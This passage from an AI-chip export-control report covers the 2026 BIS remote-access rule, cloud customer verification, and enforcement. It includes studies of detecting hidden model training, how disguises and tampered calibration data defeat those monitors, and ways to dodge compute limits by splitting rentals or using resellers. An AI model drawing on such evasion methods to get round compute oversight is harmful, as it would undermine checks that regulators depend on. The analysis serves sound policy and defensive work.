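| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Only the computing power provided to covered customers counts toward the threshold. A data center with 50 GB200 racks is below it if it rents four of them to a Chinese company and the rest to others. A fifth rack would raise the Chinese company's total from 10.4 million to almost 13 million.

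This threshold is low by the standards of the industry and earlier rules. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have an aggregate TPP of 540 million, 45 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to scrutinize data centers of more than 10 megawatts, but a facility with 758 H100s, roughly the limit, needs only about 1.5 megawatts.

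Computing power below the threshold is still useful to a developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. TPP measures speed, and the rule does not limit how long a customer may rent, so a company could do the same computation on 757 H100s by running them for about 2.7 times as long. The delay would be prohibitive for today's largest models, which take far more computation than V3 did.

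### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings that work together. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is purely digital. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, but if the operator runs them as one pool, the total is 12.7 million and the rule applies.

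Two sites count as linked only if they are connected by a network and can share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, according to AnJie Broad. Common ownership alone is not enough, so an operator has to examine how its network works as well as who owns each building. The provision addresses a technical trend, as RAND researchers quoted by Chip Briefing report that methods for training one model across distant data centers have matured rapidly since 2023.

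The rule identifies covered customers by where they or their ultimate parent are headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China. AnJie Broad advises that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders do not by themselves make a company a covered customer.

BIS also expects suppliers to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers, so that companies can't escape the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Holland & Knight thinks this broadens the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A startup that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore might still be a covered customer if an investor in Beijing controlled it.

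A license may also be necessary for indirect access, where a data center serves a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or provides models to it. This prevents a Chinese developer from hiring a foreign contractor to train its models. Taken literally, it could also cover a Malaysian software company that sells a finished model to one customer in Shanghai. BIS would have to explain how much of that company's computing power counts toward the threshold.

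A supplier needs a license only if it has knowledge of the restricted use, so BIS has specified what it expects suppliers to find out. They must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to show it to BIS. If the data center cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to have knowledge, just as if the data center had refused, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier therefore has to learn about its customer's customers, and the reliability of its evidence depends on the data center's checks.

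### The operator's duty after delivery

A data center's customers can change, so BIS also placed a duty on whoever holds the chips. If an operator starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers after the chips arrive, the operator or another responsible party must get a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell recipients about this duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

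Operators that already had large Chinese customers when the rule came out received a 90-day grace period. According to VOA (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance on December 1 that they must have permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, and that it will review requests case by case. AnJie Broad stresses that they must have obtained the license by then, not just applied for it.

At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator that applies after December 17 would miss the deadline. Applications involving Chinese customers and hundreds of chips will probably take longer than average, and many will arrive at once.

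A separate transition period lets hardware shipments that were aboard a carrier on November 19 continue under the old rules if they arrive by December 21, 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### The 50% reading of the 2023 rule

The rule's preamble contains a second, older restriction on rental, based on BIS's interpretation of the 2023 headquarters test. BIS says chips are "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company is the real purchaser or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center, with "primary" meaning more than 50% of the total compute. BIS maintains that the phrase always meant this, and it advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

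The consequences for past deals could be serious. If Tencent was to use more than half of the computing power at the Japanese data center that housed its 15,000 B200s, BIS could argue that the supplier needed a license to ship them. Only six months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had described such rentals as lawful.

National Law Review objects that BIS has in effect made the restriction retroactive. The objection has some force because the words "for an entity" contain no percentage, BIS had advised that computing services were outside the EAR, and companies had openly signed large contracts on that understanding. BIS's May 2026 guidance had also let "bona fide" operators keep using their chips.

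BIS has a better case when a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and was going to be their only user, because a supplier could reasonably have concluded that the chips were for that company. The case is weaker when an operator bought chips for general rental and later found that one Chinese tenant was using 51% of them. At the time of the export, nobody may have known who the tenant would be.

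### One data center, two Chinese tenants

Because the new threshold measures an amount of computing power and the older test measures a share, a data center can fail either one and pass the other. It is also unclear how to count more than one tenant. Suppose a data center in Johor has 1,000 H100s and rents 400 to each of two unrelated Chinese companies:

| H100s rented to Chinese tenants | TPP provided | Above 12 million? | Above 50%? |
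|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 400 of 600 | 6.3 million | No | Yes |
| One tenant with 2,000 of 10,000 | 31.7 million | Yes | No |
| Two tenants with 400 each of 1,000 | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Only if BIS combines them | Only if BIS combines them |

AnJie Broad considers it unsettled whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) could support either reading. Its summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in restricted countries, while its background section refers to "an entity". WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total.

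Counting each customer separately would fit the aim of preventing any one Chinese company from training an advanced model, but it would let a data center serve dozens of Chinese companies with 700 H100s each. Counting them together would prevent that, but a company renting 700 H100s could then find that its provider needed a license because a second Chinese customer had rented 60. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator will count all its covered customers together.

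The 50% test seems easier to apply here. BIS refers to "the" primary user, which suggests one company, and neither tenant uses more than 40%. On that reading, a data center that serves only Chinese companies could pass the older test if none of them used more than half.

### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about whether the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate a computing service. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and a significant exception to the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing. The firm also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests that officials thought they needed the legislation.

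That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026. It would extend export controls to remote access through the cloud. Nie argues in CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) that such controls also need mandatory customer checks to work. In July, Chip Briefing expected the Senate to pass the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

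BIS responds that it is still regulating chips. The EAR have long covered changes in how someone uses an item within a foreign country, and BIS counts a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. An operator that begins renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company changes the chips' use without moving them. The new control also resembles the older end-use controls on goods for missile or nuclear programs.

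This argument is strongest for new shipments, because there is an export and the exporter knows what the chips are for. It is less certain when an operator changes customers later, because BIS then has to treat a rental contract as a transfer of hardware. It is weakest for operators that continue to serve a Chinese customer, because they neither ship chips nor change how the chips are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a license for these operators would lift.

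BIS may not need to win that last argument for operators to comply. It warned existing operators that those without a license would "face future export restrictions", and nobody disputes its power to control new chip exports. A data center that cannot buy new chips will soon lose business to those that can, so most operators have a strong reason to apply for a license, whatever a court might eventually decide.

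### Early effects on Chinese developers

The best evidence of early effects comes from a late-November Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It covers two leading Chinese developers, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (maker of the GLM models). Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies, and neither company responded to its questions.

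The same report also covers a second source of pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. The two kinds of pressure are easy to confuse, because both could delay the same models:

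| Reported effect | Cause according to Reuters' sources | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned | Partly safeguards against distillation | Has happened |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Limits on rented compute | Forecast |
| Moonshot's development has slowed | Safeguards against distillation | Has happened |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas compute | Forecast |

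The rule had been in force for only about a week, so it cannot explain much of the delay that had already occurred. Its effects had only been predicted, and the prediction for Moonshot was based on a complete loss of overseas compute. The rule allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS may license some larger ones. However, Moonshot trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. That person expected Kimi K4 around mid-2027, a year after K3.

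Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines an existing model, so they slow minor releases first. He said limits on rented compute mainly affect pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities and needs the most computing power. If Chan is right, the rule's main effect will appear in the major releases of 2027. Z.ai's recent output is consistent with this. It released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, in late November, while the delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion.

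*The Information* reported that Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. According to the *Financial Times*, Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. That instruction probably has more to do with the new country licenses than with the limit on rentals.

Operators in Southeast Asia could be left with spare capacity. Many built data centers expecting long contracts with Chinese customers, and they may now have to find other tenants or obtain a license. Dechert warns lenders that the rule could reduce a data center's revenue and the value of the chips used as collateral, which would make existing loans harder to refinance. So far the evidence for unused capacity is limited to such warnings and the canceled Indonesian deal, and strong demand from customers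 elsewhere could fill some of the space.

Moonshot has stepped up its search for compute in Europe. The threshold applies there too, but most European countries are exempt from the destination-based license requirement, so operators can get chips more easily. But supply is limited, and European developers also want those chips. The RAND researchers counted about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating in Europe at the beginning of 2026, less than a tenth of their count for the United States.

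The effects will vary between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. According to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect, since few of them train their own.

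Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will have to rely more on domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is already training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next major models on Huawei chips. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but thinks relying on domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

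## Identifying cloud customers and monitoring their use

The November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers depend on foreign data centers knowing their own customers. A cloud provider is in some ways better placed to check customers than a chip seller, because it deals with a tenant for as long as the rental lasts. It can repeat its checks and cut off a tenant that fails one, while a seller has little control over a server after delivery. But the machines a provider rents out can be used for many purposes, and its customers expect it not to look at their data.

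### What a provider can see

A provider has to collect or measure certain things just to open an account, send a bill and keep the chips running. These reveal a good deal without exposing the customer's data:

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | That a company exists and who represents it | Who will use the computing power |
| Payment | Which account the money comes from | Whether the payer is acting for someone else |
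| Ownership records | Declared shareholders and parent companies | Undeclared control |
| Network origin | Where a connection appears to start | Where the user is, if the connection passes through another country |
| Chip count and hours | The most computing the tenant could have done | What the computing was for |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and often whether they are training a model | Which model, and for whom |
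| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one job | The content of the job |

Suppose a new company in Singapore asks to rent 700 H100s for a logistics website, pays from a bank account in Hong Kong and always connects from Shenzhen. None of these facts proves wrongdoing, but together they would justify questioning the customer before granting access to the chips.

### Verifying the tenant and its owners

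The provider first establishes that the customer is a real company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, would require American cloud companies to collect at least the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers and source of payment, and the internet addresses the customer connects from. Commenters had told BIS that providers had no common practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. For customers who want large amounts of AI compute, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests also requiring proof of incorporation and an outline of what the compute is for.

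Documents are getting easier to fake. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that websites already claimed to use AI to produce convincing photos of identity cards, and that the same technique might work for business records. But few companies rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider can investigate each of those companies thoroughly.

Next, the provider traces the tenant's owners. If the Singaporean company belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company that is mostly owned by a company in Beijing, the provider has to look past the first two companies to find the ultimate parent. Ownership can also change during a five-year contract. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify any new beneficial owner (a person who ultimately owns or benefits from an account) the same way they identified the original customer.

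The provider can then compare the tenant's declared use with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers declare their intended workloads and where they will deploy them, and that auditors with local expertise check these declarations against business registries and annual reports. A large compute bill would attract attention if the tenant were a small biology laboratory, but not if it were an AI startup. Repeating the comparison makes it more useful, because a tenant whose use outgrows its stated project gives the provider a specific discrepancy to ask about.

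### Auditing the compute provided

A provisioning audit checks how much computing power a provider has supplied to each customer. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider would compile its allocation logs and billing records, calculate a total for each customer and report twice a year. The calculation is:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

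The November rule allows a tenant at most 757 H100s without a license. At 40% utilization, meaning that the tenant's program achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed, these chips perform about 7.8 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision in 30 days. At that rate, the tenant would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

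The result is only as accurate as the utilization figure. If the provider cannot measure utilization and assumes 40% when it is actually 20%, it will report twice the real amount. The November rule avoids this problem by limiting capacity instead of accumulated work, so an auditor only needs to know which chips a tenant can use at any one time.

An auditor can also check whether a provider has failed to declare a customer. A data center with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its bills cover 6 million, the remaining 1.2 million are either idle time or an undeclared customer using the equivalent of 1,667 chips full-time. Power records would help distinguish the two. But the provider keeps most of these records, so the audit also needs an independent count of the chips.

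### Telling training from inference

The November rule counts rented chips the same way whether the tenant uses them to train models or to run finished ones (inference). The difference matters for other rules. BIS guidance of May 2025, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, treats training for companies headquartered in China as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. Proposed international limits on AI development also mostly concern training.

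Training leaves physical traces because it involves steps that inference doesn't. Both run data forward through the model, but in training the chips then work backward through the model to calculate corrections, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and update its parameters. In 2026, researchers tested four ways of detecting the difference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The method suits cloud providers because their tenants do not control the software that collects the readings. A data center's owner controls that software and could forge the readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses an external probe clamped around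 a chip's power cables.

The other two tests looked for patterns over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that needs only a power meter for the whole facility. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the facility's power draw rise and fall rhythmically. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip doing permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of prohibited training.

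| Test | Data | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center power | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
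| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected, if the reference recording is sound |

The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the best one in the simulated data center required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. So a monitor that misses some training can still make hidden training much more expensive.

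Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, but most of its alarms could still be false in a cloud where most customers are honest. If a provider checked 100 training jobs and 10,000 others, it would get about 99 correct alarms and 306 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. The provider could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more training runs.

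The simulated facility is also a poor model of a shared cloud, because one job drew 90% of its variable power. A tenant with 700 of a data center's 10,000 chips would be much harder to pick out at the main meter. Kimpson's method can fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record permitted work to calibrate the monitor. The monitor can then classify some hidden training as permitted and raise no alarm. In one such failure, training made up only about 5% of the calibration data, and a test run of ordinary training did not reveal the problem. The inspectors would have to control what runs during the recording.

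Kimpson's model had just 168 million parameters, and only Rahman and Tajdari tested many types of chip. Their telemetry is the most practical of the four for a provider monitoring its tenants, and it worked reasonably well against unfamiliar disguises, with an average accuracy of 92%. The external probes are better suited to a regulator that distrusts the provider, but nobody has yet tested them on a working data center.

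### Tenants who act for someone else

Even a perfect classifier could detect only that a tenant is training a model, not who the model is for. If a Malaysian company lawfully rents the chips and trains a model for a customer in Beijing, every reading from the chips is consistent with its contract. The provider might notice an unexplained payment or a large data transfer, but a finished model is an ordinary file that the tenant can send on from its own office after the rental ends. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

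The November rule covers such arrangements, so providers now have to ask about them. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises asking who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. But the tenant supplies the answer, and the provider has few ways to check it. Nominees, who hold shares or sign contracts on someone else's behalf, exploit the same weakness.

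Resellers can hide end customers from cloud providers. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a reseller may see one customer when there are 50. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers require identity checks from their foreign resellers and drop any that failed to carry them out within 30 days. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because the providers treat that number as confidential business information.

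### Splitting work among providers

A company can also stay below a limit by renting from several providers. Three unrelated operators could each rent it 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, without exceeding the threshold. The company would then have 2,100 H100s, slightly more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule counts linked data centers together, but an operator may not know that its tenant has chips elsewhere.

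Splitting the work between sites hardly matters for running finished models, because each site can serve different users. Training is harder to divide because, in the usual method, all the chips share their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes. The H100s in a server exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, but a 10-gigabit connection between two sites carries only 1.25 gigabytes per second, so one transfer takes almost two minutes. If the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle more than 90% of the time.

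Some newer methods have each site train by itself for hundreds of steps before it shares its results. With 500 steps between transfers, each site in this example computes for 83 minutes and then waits for two minutes, so it loses about 2% of its time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between transfers, which may make the training less efficient. Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model.

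Slow connections therefore no longer reliably prevent a company from splitting a medium-sized training run. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large one, and the RAND researchers' account of rapid progress since 2023 is consistent with that warning. But splitting becomes unwieldy at the scale of the leading developers. To match the 15,000 B200s that Tencent reserved in Japan, a company would need to coordinate 46 separate rentals of up to 333 chips each, and any provider might discover the arrangement.

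Providers could detect more splitting if they shared information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one American banks use to share signs of fraud. Scher and Thiergart favor a physical limit, in which a group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so the group could still serve users. The newer training methods make such a limit harder to set. In the example above, sharing corrections every 10 seconds takes an average of 14 gigabytes per second, while sharing every 500 steps takes only 28 megabytes per second. A limit would have to be well below 28 megabytes per second.

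### The 2024 proposal and data centers inside the United States

The US government came close to requiring all US cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. President Trump ordered such rules in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. On January 29, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule to carry out both orders.

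Each provider would have designed its own identification program that met BIS's minimum requirements, kept the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certified every year that the program was up to date. It would also have told BIS how often it failed to verify a foreign customer. BIS could have restricted accounts from countries or people linked to cyberattacks, but the proposal did not prohibit renting chips to Chinese companies.

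The proposal had gaps. Providers would have collected basic information from all customers but verified only foreign customers and owners, so a front company with an American owner on paper could have avoided verification. The proposal also did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as US providers.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. That January, the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's order, which had mandated the provisions on resellers and AI training. No final rule appears to have followed.

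The November rule did not fill this gap because it does not cover data centers inside the United States. Even a change of tenant at one of them falls outside the rule, since the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, as National Law Review points out.

Other restrictions do apply in the United States. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who help train a model for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country may need a license if they know it will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This doesn't cover ordinary commercial training or providers who are unaware of the model's intended use. US investigators and courts can easily reach American data centers, so the government could impose identity checks there more easily than in Malaysia. Omitting them is therefore hard to justify if the aim is to limit Chinese developers'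 access to computing power.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia had already begun to impose its own limit. On November 3, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Sales staff passed this on verbally, with no written notice. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* adds that Nvidia introduced the condition in the summer for future contracts worldwide and has cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

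The reports are inconsistent about what the percentage measures. The Standard refers to services and TechRadar to revenue, while CNBC reported a limit on the share of chips. These measures can differ considerably. For example, a Chinese tenant paying high prices could provide half of a data center's revenue while using a third of its chips.

Nvidia's condition resembles BIS's 50% reading of the 2023 rule, but it apparently counts all Chinese customers together. A data center with two unrelated Chinese tenants using 40% each might pass BIS's test but would fail Nvidia's. Neither test sets an absolute limit, so an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition.

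After BIS announced that rule, some chip sellers went further and warned specialized cloud companies that they would get no more Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*, which relays CNBC's reporting. The law still allows rentals below the threshold, but under a complete ban the seller doesn't have to work out how much each tenant uses. A supplier can also enforce a ban faster than any regulator, by refusing the next order. Cloud companies have no obvious way to appeal. One in Singapore complained that it was difficult to find enough customers outside China and the United States.

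### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. Identity records contain personal data, and some companies that commented on the US plans wanted assurance that the plans would comply with European and Californian privacy law. BIS dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It also proposed that providers restrict staff access to the records and give legitimate customers a way to contest a failed identity check.

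Monitoring the chips can put trade secrets at risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, so a probe that takes millions of readings a second could reveal more than whether a chip is training. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting less detail. The facility meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needs only two readings a second, and Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry uses one.

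Another option is confidential computing, in which the chip runs the customer's program in a protected area that even the data center's staff cannot read, and produces cryptographic proof of which program is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how customers could use this to prove particular facts about their work to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest. For example, a customer might prove that it was running an approved inference program while keeping its model secret. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government. The proof also cannot show whom the customer is running the program for.

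The cost of identifying customers depends mostly on how many a provider has to check. BIS estimated the cost of its 2024 proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, largely because it did not know how many companies the rule would cover. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, pointed out that the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include companies that merely direct or speed up internet traffic. Small companies, which make up most of the membership of the trade association i2Coalition, would have been affected most (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

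Checking only large customers would avoid most of this burden. BIS expected each identity check to take about 20 minutes. At that rate, a provider with a million customers would spend more than 330,000 hours checking them all. Spending two full working days on each of its 200 largest AI customers would take about 3,200 hours, and those are the customers who could train an advanced model. A size threshold encourages companies to split their rentals to stay below it, so it would work best if providers also shared limited information about customers just under the threshold.

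Some commenters warned that strict rules would drive foreign customers to providers elsewhere, and the technology news site The Stack made a similar point about hackers in its criticism of the 2021 order. This objection is strong against checks on ordinary web servers, which anyone can rent almost anywhere, but weaker for advanced AI chips, because most come from American companies and a foreign provider that uses them is already subject to the November rule.

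## Investigations, penalties and the countries in between

A missing server or an unexplained cloud tenant is only a lead. Someone then has to establish who broke which rule and impose a penalty that the violator can't ignore. For the United States, BIS and the Justice Department do this. But many of the chips, witnesses and records in a diversion case are in other countries, whose governments have their own laws and reasons to help or hold back.

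### From a lead to a case

Investigations can begin with a tip or with government monitoring. An anonymous tip began Singapore's fraud case and led to police raids on 22 locations in one day, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. In a joint statement of November 17, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said the Megaspeed investigation began with Commerce's own monitoring for signs of chip diversion.

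The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a note by a trade law firm, uses the case to show how an inquiry can develop. Investigators first asked the supplier, Nvidia, for records of direct and indirect sales. They then inspected the customer and interviewed its chief executive before the Justice Department took over. The firm warns that officials may study a reseller's transactions through its supplier's records before contacting the reseller.

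BIS can bring a civil case itself and does not have to prove intent. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove the violation was willful.

Most suspected violations lead to something milder than a criminal conviction. In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent 455 warning letters, made 705 detentions and 232 seizures, and completed 53 civil actions, while its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. These numbers cover all of the bureau's cases, including firearms smuggled to Mexico, and AI chips account for a small part of them. By the two departments' count, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

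### Penalties and whom they reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is usually greater, since a single eight-chip H100 server costs more than half of $374,474. Agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation every year, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the necessary price data, as Vought explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

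| Tool | Maximum or effect | Reach over a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, per violation | Applies in law, but hard to collect without US assets or business |
| Criminal prosecution | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Needs an arrest, an extradition or a voluntary appearance |
| Temporary denial order | Bars a company from transactions under the EAR for up to 180 days, renewable | Strong, because it binds suppliers too |
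| Denial order after conviction | The same bar for up to ten years | Strong, but only after a US conviction |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a license, usually refused | Strong, and needs no charges |

Fines work best against companies that want to keep doing business in the United States. Bosch had that reason to settle, but a shell company in Hong Kong can stop responding to US authorities. Prosecution is similarly limited when a defendant is a fugitive, as in the Super Micro case.

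Denial orders and the Entity List avoid this problem because they work through the target's suppliers. Anyone who takes part in an export transaction with a denied company breaks US law. BIS can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if it needs to prevent an imminent or ongoing violation. But neither tool recovers chips already delivered, and the people behind a listed company can set up another.

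### Profit against the chance of punishment

A smuggler who cares only about money will be deterred if the expected penalty exceeds the profit:

chance of being caught and punished × penalty > profit

Dividing the profit by the penalty gives the break-even chance. Below it, smuggling pays on average.

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips. Suppose that all of them reached buyers and that the scheme made a profit of 50%, or $80 million, which is the low end of the markups Epoch AI considers plausible. The break-even chance then depends on what the smugglers would lose:

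| Penalty | Amount | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil fine | $320 million | 25% |
| Fine equal to the chips' value | $160 million | 50% |
| Only what the government seized in the operation | About $50 million | None, because the profit is larger |

The chance of punishment is probably below 25%. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but a scheme can be exposed in a newspaper without being penalized. If half of the exposed schemes ended in the maximum fine, the chance of punishment would be 12.5% and the expected penalty would be $40 million, half of the assumed profit.

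The risk of prison changes this calculation for anyone within reach of an American court. But the people who take that risk may earn only a small part of the profit, while buyers and organizers in China face much less of it.

The same arithmetic looks better for large manufacturers. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS called this the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million if the fine was twice their value. With a profit of 20% on those sales, or $25 million, the break-even chance would be 10%. Bosch's penalties came to $36 million for about $72 million of goods, a quarter of the maximum. At the same profit margin, its break-even chance would be 40%. (Bosch also reached a separate settlement with the Justice Department, which would lower that number.)

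Raising the maximum fine would therefore do little to deter smugglers who can't pay the current one. A higher chance of being caught would deter both smugglers and manufacturers, but increasing that chance requires investigators.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS received $191 million for fiscal year 2025, based on Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The article reported that a House committee had proposed $303 million for 2026, but Congress enacted only $235 million. For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* includes the full amount, but Congress may again enact less than the committee proposed.

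Most of the new money would go to enforcement. In testimony from July, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for these increases as the head of BIS:

| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The officials abroad matter most for chips, because they carry out about 88% of BIS's end-use checks from embassies and consulates. If there were also 25 of them in fiscal 2025, they averaged roughly 65 checks each, covering all kinds of goods and often several countries. Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. An analyst writing in CyberScoop compared the unit's $122 million with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case alone.

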